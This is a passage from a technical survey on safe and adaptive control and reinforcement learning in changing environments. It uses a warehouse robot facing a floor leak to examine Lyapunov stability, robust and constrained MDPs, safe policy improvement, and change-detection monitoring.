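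Suppose the gain has settled at 2.41 when a leak abruptly raises $a$ from 1 to 5. The robot swings out to about 26 centimetres before the gain grows enough to bring it back. A smaller initial distance only delays the swing. After the jump $a$ is constant again, so the original proof applies from the new starting point, with a larger $V(0)$.

The controller may still be stable even though the proof fails. If $a$ always stays below some number $\bar a$, the engineer can replace $a$ with $\bar a$ in the Lyapunov function and get $\dot V=(a-\bar a-1)x^2\le -x^2$. The robot then returns to the line however fast $a$ varies. This works because any sufficiently high gain suits this simple robot. Where no single setting suits all conditions, Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the more modest aim of keeping the errors bounded and in proportion to the size of the variations and disturbances.

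### Stability without learning

In the example, the gain ends at 2.41. It would have ended at a different value if the robot had started further from the line, so $a$ cannot be inferred from it. The robot can stay on the line indefinitely without knowing $a$, because it receives no more data about $a$ once it is there.

Learning the unknown numbers requires persistent excitation. If $\phi(t)$ is the list of measured quantities that the unknown numbers multiply, there must be a window length $T$ and a number $\alpha>0$ such that, for every $t$,

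$$\int_t^{t+T}\phi(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)^{\top}\,d\tau\ \ge\ \alpha I .$$

In other words, the measurements have to keep varying in every direction. Suppose an uneven floor pushes the robot sideways at a speed of $\theta_1+\theta_2v$, where $v$ is its driving speed. A robot that always drives at 2 metres per second and measures a push of 0.10 metres per second cannot tell whether the push is constant or proportional to its driving speed. At 1 metre per second, the push would still be 0.10 if it were constant, but 0.05 if it were proportional. The robot therefore has to vary its speed to find out, and do so again whenever the floor may have changed.

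Persistent excitation plays much the same role as the reachability assumption in regret bounds, and it has a similar drawback. The controller has to probe the system to identify it, but also be cautious to keep it stable, a conflict that Feldbaum described in 1960 as dual control.

### What the formula leaves out

Every real controller ignores some dynamics, such as the delay in a motor. In 1982, Rohrs and colleagues showed by simulation that these ignored dynamics can make standard adaptive controllers unstable. Their plant closely matched the controller's simple model except for some fast dynamics. A command at an unfavourable frequency, or a small persistent disturbance, drove the controller's settings to values that made the system unstable.

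Suppose the robot's steering command passes through a filter and a motor, each with a lag of 0.1 seconds. With $a=1$ and a fixed gain, the system is stable only if the gain is between 1 and 16.2. Now let the floor slope slightly, so that the robot slides sideways at 0.1 metres per second. It settles at a distance of $0.1/(k-1)$ metres from the line. This distance is never zero, so the gain keeps rising. With $\gamma=100$, it reaches 16.2 after about 20 minutes. By then the robot is within 7 millimetres of the line, and its steering appears to have improved steadily. Then it starts to oscillate, and because the rule raises the gain whenever the robot is off the line, the oscillations push the gain further above the stable range.

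The 1967 crash of an X-15 rocket plane, which killed the pilot Michael Adams, is the best-known accident involving adaptive flight control. The plane's MH-96 control system kept its gains as high as it could without causing strong oscillations. The accident board attributed the loss of control mainly to the pilot's distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo. An electrical disturbance had also degraded the control system and added to his workload. The aircraft came out of the resulting spin in a steep dive from which it might still have recovered. But the MH-96 began to oscillate and did not lower its pitch gain as the air grew denser, which contributed to the aircraft's break-up. The MH-96 predated the Lyapunov-based designs and had no proof of stability, so the accident does not contradict theirs.

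Annaswamy and Fradkov group the repairs that followed Rohrs's work into two kinds. Some researchers kept the adjustment rule and required persistently exciting commands. Others changed the rule, for example by making the controller ignore small errors, by limiting its settings to a fixed range, or by letting them decay. With the decay rule $\dot k=\gamma x^2-0.01k$, the gain on the sloping floor settles at about 5.3, well inside the stable range, but the robot stays 2.3 centimetres off the line. Even on a level floor, it now settles 1 centimetre away, because the gain decays until the robot starts to drift again. These repairs guarantee bounded error under limited disturbances instead of zero error under ideal conditions, and they also require limits on the ignored dynamics.

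### Regret for linear systems that vary

The stability proof does not account for how much steering effort the controller uses. In linear-quadratic control, the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic in the state and the control, so engineers can judge an adaptive controller by how close it comes to the lowest possible cost. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the 1980s guarantees for this problem were all asymptotic. Such guarantees give no figure for a run of finite length, and later work used regret instead.

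Luo, Gupta and Kolar (2022), in *Dynamic Regret Minimization for Control of Non-stationary Linear Dynamical Systems*, let the unknown dynamics vary by a total of $V_T$ over $T$ steps. Their algorithm detects changes without knowing $V_T$, and its dynamic regret is of order $V_T^{2/5}T^{3/5}$. With constants set to one, a million steps and a total variation of 10, this rate gives 10,000, compared with about 21,500 for the bandit rate $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. This rate is better because the cost is nearly flat around the best controller, so a small error $\varepsilon$ in the estimated dynamics raises the cost by only about $\varepsilon^2$.

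The theorem assumes that the algorithm always has access to a stabilising controller, though not necessarily a good one. For the robot, someone must supply a gain above $a$ both before and after the leak, whereas the adaptive controller in the Lyapunov proof has to find such a gain itself. The regret bound therefore applies to improving a controller that already prevents runaway errors, and does not show how to find one after an unexpected change.

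In *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems*, Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues (2021) study linear systems with disturbances that need not be random. They prove that no algorithm can have sublinear regret against two standard classes of controllers unless the system's variability also grows sublinearly. A similar limit applies to MDPs.

### Planning for the worst model

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ of possible models. The planner chooses the policy that maximises the reward under the worst model in the set. If the true dynamics belong to the set, the policy is guaranteed to achieve at least the value the planner calculated.

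Planning is tractable under an independence assumption, which specialists call rectangularity. It lets the worst case choose the probabilities for each state and action separately. The planner can then work backwards one step at a time, using

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal U(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big],$$

where $a$ is again an action and $\beta$ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. For general sets without this independence, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that the problem is NP-hard.

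Assuming independence can make the planner too pessimistic. Suppose the robot's route crosses two aisles, and a pipe can leak into either of them but not both. Driving fast earns 1.0 minus 0.3 for each wet aisle, so it earns at least 0.7. Driving slowly earns 0.6. A planner that treats the aisles as independent allows for both being wet, which would reduce the reward for driving fast to 0.4, so it chooses to drive slowly.

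A larger set can also lower the average reward. In the earlier delivery example, driving fast earns 1.0 on a dry floor and 0.2 on a wet one, while driving slowly earns 0.6 either way. The robot has to choose its speed before it knows whether the floor is wet. The table shows what a robust planner does if it allows for different chances of a wet floor, when the true chance is 10%.

| Highest chance in the set | Choice | Guaranteed reward | Average reward earned |
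|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fast | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30% | Fast | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 60% | Slow | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100% | Slow | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Going from 30% to 60% reduces the robot's reward by about a third. But if the planner allows for a 30% chance and the true chance is 60%, the robot drives fast and earns 0.52, well below its supposed guarantee of 0.76.

The worst-case loss grows with the length of the episode, because the worst case can occur at every step. If the uncertainty set allows an extra collision risk of 0.1% per step, a trip of 600 steps has a worst-case collision risk of about 45%. At 0.01% per step, it is about 6%.

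### Planning with a limit on drift

If the environment drifts slowly, the planner can start with a small set of possible dynamics and enlarge it for steps further ahead. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) takes this approach. Its planner is given the exact current dynamics and a bound $L_p$ on how much they can change per step. The change is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum total of probability times distance moved needed to turn one distribution into another.

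For a step $n$ steps ahead, the planner allows for a change of up to $nL_p$ in the transition probabilities. In the worst case, it moves as much probability as this limit permits to the worst next state and lowers the reward by the most it could have drifted. Suppose braking leads either to a safe stop or, with probability 0.01, to a collision, and the two outcomes are one unit apart. With $L_p=0.001$, the worst-case collision probability is 0.11 at 100 steps ahead and 0.31 at 300. At 990 steps ahead, or 99 seconds at ten decisions a second, the planner has to treat a collision as certain. After every real step, it receives the current dynamics and plans again.

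This method, called Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS), simplifies the problem by comparing each future step only with the present. The worst case can then jump between extremes faster than the true drift could, so the calculated value stays conservative but becomes more pessimistic. The search also takes a lot of computation. For a robot with 100 states and three actions, each further step of look-ahead can multiply the number of branches by 300. Six steps, or 0.6 seconds of driving, produce up to $7\times10^{14}$ branches.

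Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a small grid with two goals, each across a bridge between holes. The right-hand goal was closer, but either bridge could become slippery. RATS always headed left, where it had more room for error, while a planner that assumed no further change always headed right. That planner did well if the left bridge became slippery and badly if the right one did. The return of RATS varied much less. In the worst 5% of runs, RATS also had a higher average return than a planner that knew the future dynamics, because that planner maximised its average over all runs. The experiment illustrates the guarantee, but the grid was small enough for the search to reach the end of every path.

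The leak breaks both assumptions. It changes the collision probability by 0.90 at once, and a robot that has not detected the leak does not know the current dynamics. If the limit on change were high enough to allow such a jump, the planner would have to plan for collisions almost everywhere.

### Caution after a detected change

A planner that is always cautious loses reward while conditions are stable. *BAPR* (Zhang and Zheng, 2026), a preprint, instead makes a deep learning agent more cautious after it detects a change. It combines soft actor-critic with a detector that keeps a probability distribution over the time since the last change. The agent trains several value networks and penalises actions on which they disagree. The penalty increases when rewards or value estimates become surprising and falls as the agent regains confidence.

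The main theorem concerns a planning update that averages over several possible modes of the environment, such as dry and wet, weighted by the agent's belief in each. The update is a contraction, so it multiplies any error in the values by at most the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, for example, 100 updates reduce the error to at most 37% of its original size. The guarantee requires the belief to stay fixed during the update, because the factor can exceed one if the belief depends on the values. Zhang and Zheng checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

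This verification makes errors in the algebra unlikely, but it does not show that the theorem applies to the agent. The theorem's update uses separate dynamics for each mode. The agent instead has one set of value networks for all modes and reduces the detector's output to a single number that sets the penalty. Zhang and Zheng acknowledge that the bound is only a design intuition for the implemented agent.

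In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the detector caught 13 of 22 changes, with a median delay of 13 training iterations. An agent that misses a change has no reason to become more cautious. On another simulated robot, removing the detector reduced the average return by 21%, and removing only the variable caution reduced it by 9%. Each of these variants had three training runs, and the returns varied by more than 20% between runs, so the 9% difference could easily be chance. Removing the module that identifies the current mode reduced the return by 47%, but the simulator had supplied the correct modes during training. A later version of the preprint uses the name BAPR for a different method, which corrects for known changes in how the motors respond. According to that version, arbitrary changes in dynamics would require another mechanism.

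Results are firmer for small MDPs. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) proves near-optimal bounds on false alarms and detection delay for a related detector in piecewise stationary environments with finitely many states.

### Which guarantees cover learned policies?

The Lyapunov proof extends to some neural networks. If the unknown part of the dynamics is a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as the outputs of a network's frozen hidden layers, the unknown weights can take the place of $a$. Any remaining error acts as a disturbance, so the robust version of the theorem applies if the engineer can bound that error. When training changes every layer, the output no longer depends linearly on the unknown weights, and the standard proof does not apply. Annaswamy and Fradkov add that proving stability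 is difficult for reinforcement learning in general, because it optimises an average over random disturbances, and that average can be good even when some runs are unstable.

Robust MDPs place fewer restrictions on how a policy is produced. An engineer can fix any policy, including a trained neural network, and calculate its worst-case value with the same backward recursion, omitting the step that chooses an action. The result is a valid guarantee if the true dynamics stay inside the uncertainty set and the states are few enough to list. A robot with a camera has too many states to list, and it is also hard to define a set that is certain to contain the true dynamics for every image. The guarantee applies only to the policy that was evaluated, so any further training requires a new calculation.

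The regret bound of Luo and colleagues assumes linear dynamics and relies on the stabilising controllers supplied to the algorithm, and RATS needs the current transition probabilities at every decision. A neural network can estimate these probabilities, but the guarantee must then include the estimation error, which is largest just after an unnoticed change.

Even where the formula is right, an adaptive controller may have to adapt all over again when earlier conditions return. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* points out that model-free versions of adaptive control typically have no memory of earlier dynamics. One remedy in Annaswamy and Fradkov's survey is to keep several models, switch to whichever currently has the smallest error, and fine-tune it. At the wet loading dock, such a controller could return to its wet-floor model within a few measurements,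 if someone had included one or the controller had stored one after an earlier leak.

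## Can an agent respect safety limits while it is still adapting?

An adaptive controller can keep a robot near its line, and a robust planner can guarantee a minimum reward, but neither limits the number of near-misses while the robot is still learning about a leak. A constrained MDP adds such a limit. Theorists have extended constrained MDPs to changing environments, but most of their bounds limit only the total violation over a long run. The theorems that rule out violations from the first episode assume that the agent already knows a safe policy and that this policy stays safe.

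### What counts as a violation?

Let $G_k(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ in episode $k$, and let $b$ be the limit on that cost. The best policy for that episode earns the most reward among those with $G_k(\pi)\le b$. If each near-miss has a cost of one unit, the earlier limit of ten near-misses per thousand trips corresponds to $b=0.01$.

The weakest promise is that the agent meets the limit on average. The constraint violation over $K$ episodes is then

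$$\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(G_k(\pi_k)-b\big)\Big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Safe episodes offset unsafe ones, so a robot that has all ten of its near-misses soon after the leak has a violation of zero. The strict version, $\sum_k[G_k(\pi_k)-b]_+$, adds up only the excesses. If the robot averages 0.2 near-misses per trip on the first 50 wet trips, this comes to $50\times0.19=9.5$.

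A sublinear bound lets the total violation grow, as long as the average per episode tends to zero. With constants set to one, a bound of order $K^{3/4}$ permits about 31,600 near-misses above the limit over a million episodes. The limit itself allows 10,000, so the robot could have about 41,600 near-misses, more than four times the limit. Over ten million episodes, the permitted excess per episode falls from 0.032 to 0.018, but the total excess rises to about 178,000.

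The strictest guarantee is that no step ever breaks the limit, but theorems about constrained MDPs usually prove something weaker. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, call an algorithm safe if its expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. If the limit is 0.01 expected near-misses per trip, a robot that just meets it on every trip is safe in this sense but still has about ten near-misses per thousand trips.

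### Limits that change unpredictably

Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation of the safety limit when an adversary chooses the costs. Their proof measures regret against the best fixed policy among those that satisfy the limit on average over the whole run.

Suppose the robot must make 1,000 deliveries with no more than ten near-misses in total. It earns 1.0 for each fast delivery and 0.6 for each slow one. During the first 500 deliveries, people walk in the aisles, and the robot averages 0.02 near-misses per fast delivery and 0.01 per slow one. After that, either the warehouse closes the aisles to people and the near-misses stop, or nothing changes.

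The first half of the run contains no evidence about whether the aisles will close. If they do, a robot that always drives fast earns 1,000 and has exactly ten near-misses, which is the limit, so this policy is the comparator. To match it, the robot has to drive fast from the start, which uses up the whole limit by the halfway point. If the aisles then stay open, even driving slowly adds five more near-misses. A robot that drives slowly in the first half avoids this excess, but it earns 200 less than the comparator if the aisles close. A robot that drives fast on half of the early deliveries earns 100 less than the comparator if the aisles close and exceeds the limit by 2.5 near-misses if they stay open. The lost reward and the excess near-misses both grow in proportion to the length of the run.

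The result depends on the comparator. Driving fast throughout causes twice as many near-misses as the limit allows in the first half, and meets the limit overall only because the second half is quiet. If the comparator had to respect the limit on every delivery, the robot could drive slowly until the aisles closed and lose almost nothing by comparison.

*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the demanding comparator and proves bounds that grow with the amount of change. Over $T$ episodes, the regret and the strict violation are both of order $\sqrt T+C$, where the corruption $C$ now measures changes in costs and rewards instead of dynamics. It is the total distance of the expected costs from the closest fixed table of costs, or the same total for the rewards if that is larger. If the aisles close,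 the costs of fast and slow driving change by 0.02 and 0.01 for half of the run, so $C=500\times0.03=15$. If they stay open, $C=0$. Doubling the length of the run doubles the 15, so when the aisles close the bound allows regret and violation to grow linearly with $T$, as it must.

This agent widens its confidence intervals to allow for corruption, as does the agent that Jin and colleagues designed for corrupted dynamics. It then chooses the most promising policy among those that might satisfy the limit, so it can run unsafe policies until the data rule them out. If $C$ is unknown, the agent can again try several guesses. However, the theorem requires fixed dynamics, so it covers extra people in the aisles but not a leak.

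### When the dynamics change too

Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, let the rewards, costs and dynamics all change within known variation budgets. Their agent maximises reward minus weighted cost. It raises the weight after violations and lowers it when costs are below the limit. It also restarts its estimates periodically, like the agents in unconstrained MDPs.

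The theorem also assumes either that the agent knows how much the costs and dynamics change within each period between restarts, or that some policy stays below the limit by at least a known margin $\gamma$ in every episode. The second condition, called strict feasibility, keeps the penalty weight on exceeding the limit from growing indefinitely, because the right weight is never above $H/\gamma$ for episodes of $H$ steps.

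*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) also assumes strict feasibility but claims zero violation, with or without a known budget. The agent aims for a stricter limit than the real one, so that staying well within the real limit later makes up for exceeding it early on. The zero-violation claim therefore applies to an expected total across episodes, in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

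| | Ding and Lavaei | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Variation budget | Known | Known or unknown |
| Strict feasibility | One of two alternative assumptions | Required in every episode |
| Violation, small MDPs | Order $K^{2/3}$ with strict feasibility, $K^{3/4}$ to $K^{5/6}$ without | Zero in sufficiently long runs |
| Regret, small MDPs | Order $K^{2/3}$ to $K^{3/4}$ | Order $K^{4/5}$ with known budget, $K^{8/9}$ without |
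| Do safe episodes offset unsafe ones? | Yes | Yes |

The guarantees require extremely long runs. With a limit of 0.01 near-misses per trip, the margin can be at most 0.01. For the robot with 100 states, three actions and 600 steps per trip, the minimum run length in the formula by Wei and colleagues is then nearly $10^{64}$ trips, even with the logarithmic factor set to one. With strict feasibility, the bound by Ding and Lavaei becomes informative after about $10^{26}$ trips, if the leak is the only change and the constants are also set to one.

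### A policy known to be safe

An agent can avoid violations from the start if it knows a strictly safe policy. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that such an agent can, with high probability, keep its expected cost within the limit in all $K$ episodes and have regret of order $\sqrt K$. The agent follows the safe policy until it has enough data to find others that are safe even by a pessimistic estimate.

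Stradi and colleagues' 2025 algorithm instead mixes a known safe policy with a new one. Suppose the limit on safety cost is 0.01 per trip, the known policy's cost is 0.002, and the new policy's could be as high as 0.05. The robot can use the new policy on one trip in six, because $\tfrac16\times0.05+\tfrac56\times0.002=0.01$. As its estimate of the new policy's cost improves, it can use that policy more often. Without knowing such a safe policy in advance, no algorithm can achieve both sublinear regret and safety in every episode, even in problems without states. An agent that knows only that a safe policy exists can still keep its total violation below a bound that doesn't grow with the length of the run.

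In both papers, the dynamics and the distribution of costs are the same in every episode, though Stradi and colleagues let an adversary choose the losses that the agent tries to minimise. A leak may raise the policy's cost from 0.002 to 0.02, and the robot would then break its limit by following it. The guarantee could still hold only if the policy were safe both before and after the leak and the robot used a cost estimate that was valid in both conditions.

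### Testing a new policy against the old one

Safe policy improvement uses a different idea of safety, under which an update must not make the agent perform worse than its existing policy. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, extend it to gradual change. If $k$ episodes have passed and $\rho(\pi,i)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in episode $i$, they want

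$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi_{\text{new}},k+\delta)\ \ge\ \rho(\pi_{\text{safe}},k+\delta)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

for an episode $\delta$ steps in the future.

The method, SPIN, splits the recorded episodes into two sets. It uses the first to search for a promising policy and the second to test it, because testing a policy on the data used to choose it would overestimate its performance. To estimate how a policy would have done in a past episode, SPIN reweights the recorded rewards by how much more or less likely the policy was to take the recorded actions than the policy that took them. It then fits a trend to these estimates and extends it to episode $k+\delta$.

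Suppose tyre wear reduces the reward for fast driving by 0.001 per trip, from 1.0 to 0.7 after 300 trips, while slow driving still earns 0.6. A method that ignores change would estimate the value of fast driving at 0.85, the average so far. Extrapolating the trend gives 0.65 for 50 trips ahead and 0.60 for 100.

The interval around each forecast comes from the wild bootstrap, which takes the gaps between the estimates and the fitted trend, flips their signs at random, adds them back to the trend and fits a new one. After many repetitions, the spread of the forecasts indicates their uncertainty. SPIN switches only if the lower end of the new policy's interval is above the upper end of the old policy's. If both forecasts have a margin of 0.02, fast driving passes this test for 50 trips ahead, because its lower end is 0.63 and the old policy's upper end is 0.62, but it fails for 100 trips ahead.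 Bootstrap intervals are generally exact only with unlimited data, so the stated confidence is approximate. It also applies to each update separately, so at $\alpha=0.05$ a robot that updates every week could switch to a worse policy two or three times a year.

The reweighting becomes unreliable in long episodes. If the new policy takes each recorded action with probability 0.55 and the old one assigned it probability 0.5, each step multiplies the weight by 1.1. After 600 steps, the episode has a weight of about $10^{25}$.

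The most disputed assumption is that every policy's performance follows a smooth trend, built from a fixed set of curves, plus independent noise. Chandak and colleagues chose it because limiting the change in the dynamics turned out to be too weak. They prove that if each transition distribution changes by at most $\epsilon_P$ per episode and rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, a policy's return can still change by

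$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P$$

per episode, where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\epsilon_P=0.001$, this is 9.9. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so after about 20 episodes the limit rules out nothing.

One reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS could not see what the replacement assumption implied about drift in the dynamics and rewards, and another questioned how many real problems would satisfy it. Chandak and colleagues partly answer these concerns by recommending standard checks of how well the trend fits, and they state that the assumption excludes sudden jumps. No check on earlier data could reveal a jump such as a leak on the next trip that cuts the reward for fast driving to 0.2.

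### What barrier functions need to know

A barrier function limits every step. It is positive in the permitted region and zero at its edge, and the controller may take only actions that keep it from becoming negative. If the robot is $d$ metres from a pallet, drives at speed $v$ and can brake at a rate $\beta$, it stops within $v^2/2\beta$ metres. A suitable barrier function is therefore

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2\beta}.$$

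When $h$ reaches zero, the controller brakes fully. If the actual braking rate is $\beta'$, the function then changes at the rate

$$\dot h=v\Big(\frac{\beta'}{\beta}-1\Big).$$

On the dry floor $\beta'=\beta$, so $h$ stays at zero and the robot stops just in front of the pallet. On the wet floor the braking rate is half as high, and $h$ becomes negative at once. A robot that starts braking from its full speed of 2 metres per second hits the pallet at 1.4 metres per second, although its controller obeyed the rule throughout.

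The engineer needs a lower limit on the braking rate that holds after every change, but doesn't need to know the new dynamics exactly. A controller that assumes the wet-floor rate everywhere is safe on both floors, though it starts braking two metres from the pallet instead of one.

Other methods for safe exploration need similar knowledge. According to a comparison by Anisimov and colleagues, shielding, which overrides unsafe actions, needs an abstract model of the environment, and a method that expands a region of states already known to be safe needs a learned model of the dynamics. A learned model comes with error bars, but if its data predate the leak, the true dynamics on the wet floor may fall outside them.

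### What SafeAdapt proves

Anisimov and colleagues' SafeAdapt method does not use a model of the dynamics. Instead, the engineer labels every action in every state as safe or unsafe for the original task. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to a forbidden state.

The policy network assigns a probability to each action, and the agent takes the most probable one. Suppose a state has $n$ safe actions with a combined probability above $n/(n+1)$. At least one of them then has a probability above $1/(n+1)$, and every unsafe action has a probability below that, so the agent chooses a safe action. SafeAdapt calculates a range for each network weight such that the agent's choice is safe in all labelled states for any combination of weights within the ranges. After each training step on a new task, it moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest edge.

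The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, at least one safe action in every state, an original policy that passes the test by a margin, and an agent that never acts at random. Under these assumptions, every updated policy remains safe on the original task. The theorem does not cover the new task. A robot that adapts to the wet floor would provably remain safe on the dry one, but the theorem does not limit how many pallets it could hit while learning about the wet one. The theorem also does not guarantee that the permitted ranges contain a policy that does well on either task.

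The labels also count an action as unsafe if it carries even a small chance of a collision. If the robot is moving at full speed and brakes 1.5 metres from a pallet, it has a 1% chance of a collision even on the dry floor, so braking there counts as unsafe. If coasting and accelerating there are also unsafe, the state has no safe action and the theorem does not apply. The engineer would have to forbid that state, and then every state from which the robot cannot be sure to avoid it.

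Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on small grid worlds, with ten runs per setting. In one, the agent crosses a frozen lake whose holes move between tasks. After ordinary retraining for the second lake, the agent stayed safe on 10% of its trips across the first. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, it stayed safe on 60%, and with SafeAdapt on 100%. The agent learned to cross the second lake with all three methods. Its input indicated which lake it was on, which makes it easier to keep the two behaviours separate.

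### Safety and forgetting in simulated robots

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* measures how much an agent violates safety limits while it is still adapting. In two of the three benchmarks, a simulated running robot loses and regains legs every million steps and has to stay below a speed limit. In the third, a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer without tipping a coffee mug on the table. Each of these tasks lasts two million steps, and the sequence runs twice. The experiments assume that the agent knows when the task changes. The limits are also soft, so the aim is to keep violations low on average.

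The table compares four of the algorithms on the two-legged robot and the arm. PPO ignores the limits. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and CPPO-PID are safe learning methods designed for fixed environments. Safe EWC, which the paper proposes, subtracts the cost from the reward and uses EWC to protect what the agent has learned. The cost is the number of time steps above the speed limit for the two-legged robot, and the mug's total tilt in degrees for the arm.

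| Algorithm | Runner: reward | Runner: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

When the arm moved from the faucet to the button, CPO's costs spiked, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They spiked again when the button task returned, which suggests that the agent had forgotten how to keep the mug upright. Safe EWC avoided these spikes, but it completed only 14% of tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. An arm that does very little has few chances to tip the mug, so Safe EWC's low cost is weak evidence that it learned to work safely. The results for the running robots have a similar problem, because a robot that runs badly seldom exceeds the speed limit.

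Each algorithm had only five runs per benchmark. The standard deviations, which also include differences between tasks, often exceed the average costs. For PPO on the arm, the standard deviation is 245,724. The ranking of the safer methods is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt about the large gap between PPO and the constrained methods on the runner.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, which tries to adjust the limits before conditions get worse. It combines three mechanisms. The first adjusts requirements such as following distance to current and predicted conditions. The second makes the agent more cautious if the predicted speed of change exceeds the fastest change from which it has recently recovered. The third divides the remaining cost budget over the remaining steps, which prevents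 the agent from using it all in a short period.

In a simulated motorway merge with strong changes in traffic and sensor noise, an unconstrained agent averaged 165.10 violations, an agent with fixed constraints 4.76, and *LILAC+* 1.55. The fixed constraints account for 98% of the total reduction. *LILAC+* removed about two thirds of the remaining violations and earned 8% less reward than the agent with fixed constraints. The test favours *LILAC+* because the detector reads the current conditions directly from the simulator. Tomashevskiy warns that the constraints can be wrong if a change is abrupt or unlike those the predictor has learned, and that the method gives no guarantee if no safe action is left.

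### When looking for danger is dangerous

A real agent has to discover the change through its own actions, and this can conflict with the safety limit. Suppose the floor is either dry or wet, and the difference matters only when the robot brakes late at full speed. If the robot never does this, it collects the same data on both floors, so no algorithm can tell them apart. But braking late at full speed on the wet floor carries a 0.91 probability of hitting the pallet.

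Suppose the limit is 0.02 expected collisions per trip, and the robot believes that the floor is wet with probability $p$. Braking late once has a collision risk of $0.91p+0.01(1-p)$, which is within the limit only if $p$ is at most about 1.1%. Once the robot has good reason to suspect a leak, the limit therefore rules out the late braking that would confirm the leak. The robot then has to stay slow even after the floor has dried, unless it ignores the limit and takes the risk, as DARLING does on its random probing trips.

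The conflict disappears if the agent can get the same information from a safe action. The robot could brake from full speed in an empty aisle, or brake from half speed and calculate its stopping distance from full speed. Each test relies on an assumption about the new dynamics. The first assumes that the empty aisle is as wet as the one with the pallet. The second assumes that grip at half speed predicts grip at full speed, which is false if the tyres slip only at full speed.

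## Can monitoring and a fallback controller make up for a missing guarantee?

If engineers cannot prove that a learning agent will stay safe after a change, they can monitor it and have a simpler fallback controller take over when the monitor detects a problem. This approach, called runtime assurance, does not require a proof about the learned policy, but the monitor has to detect the problem early enough and the fallback controller has to work under the new conditions.

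### How long does it take to notice a change?

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with such alarms. A detector receives one observation at a time, and at an unknown moment their distribution changes from $P_0$ to $P_1$. A more sensitive detector notices the change sooner but also raises more false alarms. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, no detector with a given limit on false alarms has the shortest expected delay for every possible moment of change. In 1971 Lorden therefore proposed comparing detectors by their worst-case expected delay. If false alarms are on average $m$ observations apart, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

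$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln m}{D(P_1\,\|\,P_0)}.$$

$D$ is the KL divergence, which here measures the average evidence of the change in each new observation, in nats. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, explains intuitively that the detector needs $\ln m$ nats of evidence before it can raise an alarm and gains $D$ nats per observation.

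Suppose the warehouse robot has a fault, such as a wheel slip, in 1% of its steps, and the rate rises to 2%. Then

$$D=0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.01}+0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99}\approx0.0039 .$$

If the engineer allows one false alarm per million steps, $\ln m$ is 13.8 and detection takes about 3,500 steps, or about six minutes at ten decisions a second. In that time the robot has about 70 faults, 35 more than at the old rate.

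The standard detector is CUSUM (cumulative sum). In this example, it keeps a score that rises by 0.69 with each fault and falls by 0.01 with each fault-free step, but never below zero. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 13.8, which takes at least 20 faults. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) points out that a threshold of $\ln m$ is enough to respect the false-alarm limit, but it can be higher than necessary. Here it would produce one false alarm in several hundred million steps. A threshold of about 7.7 would produce one per million steps and shorten the delay to about 1,800 steps, with 18 extra faults. The simple formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. CUSUM with an exactly tuned threshold is optimal by Lorden's criterion, a 1986 result that *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre-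 and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) cites, so no detector can do better than about 1,800 steps in the worst case.

By the simple formula, making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens the detection delay by only a third. The size of the change in the fault rate affects the delay far more. If the rate jumps to 10% rather than to 2%, detection takes about 96 steps, and about nine extra faults occur in that time.

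The leak is a much larger change, since it raises the chance of a collision from 0.01 to 0.91 when the robot brakes late at full speed. An alarm set to sound after three collisions in a row would give about one false alarm per million late stops. It would detect the leak quickly, after 3.6 late stops on average, but only once the robot had hit something at least three times.

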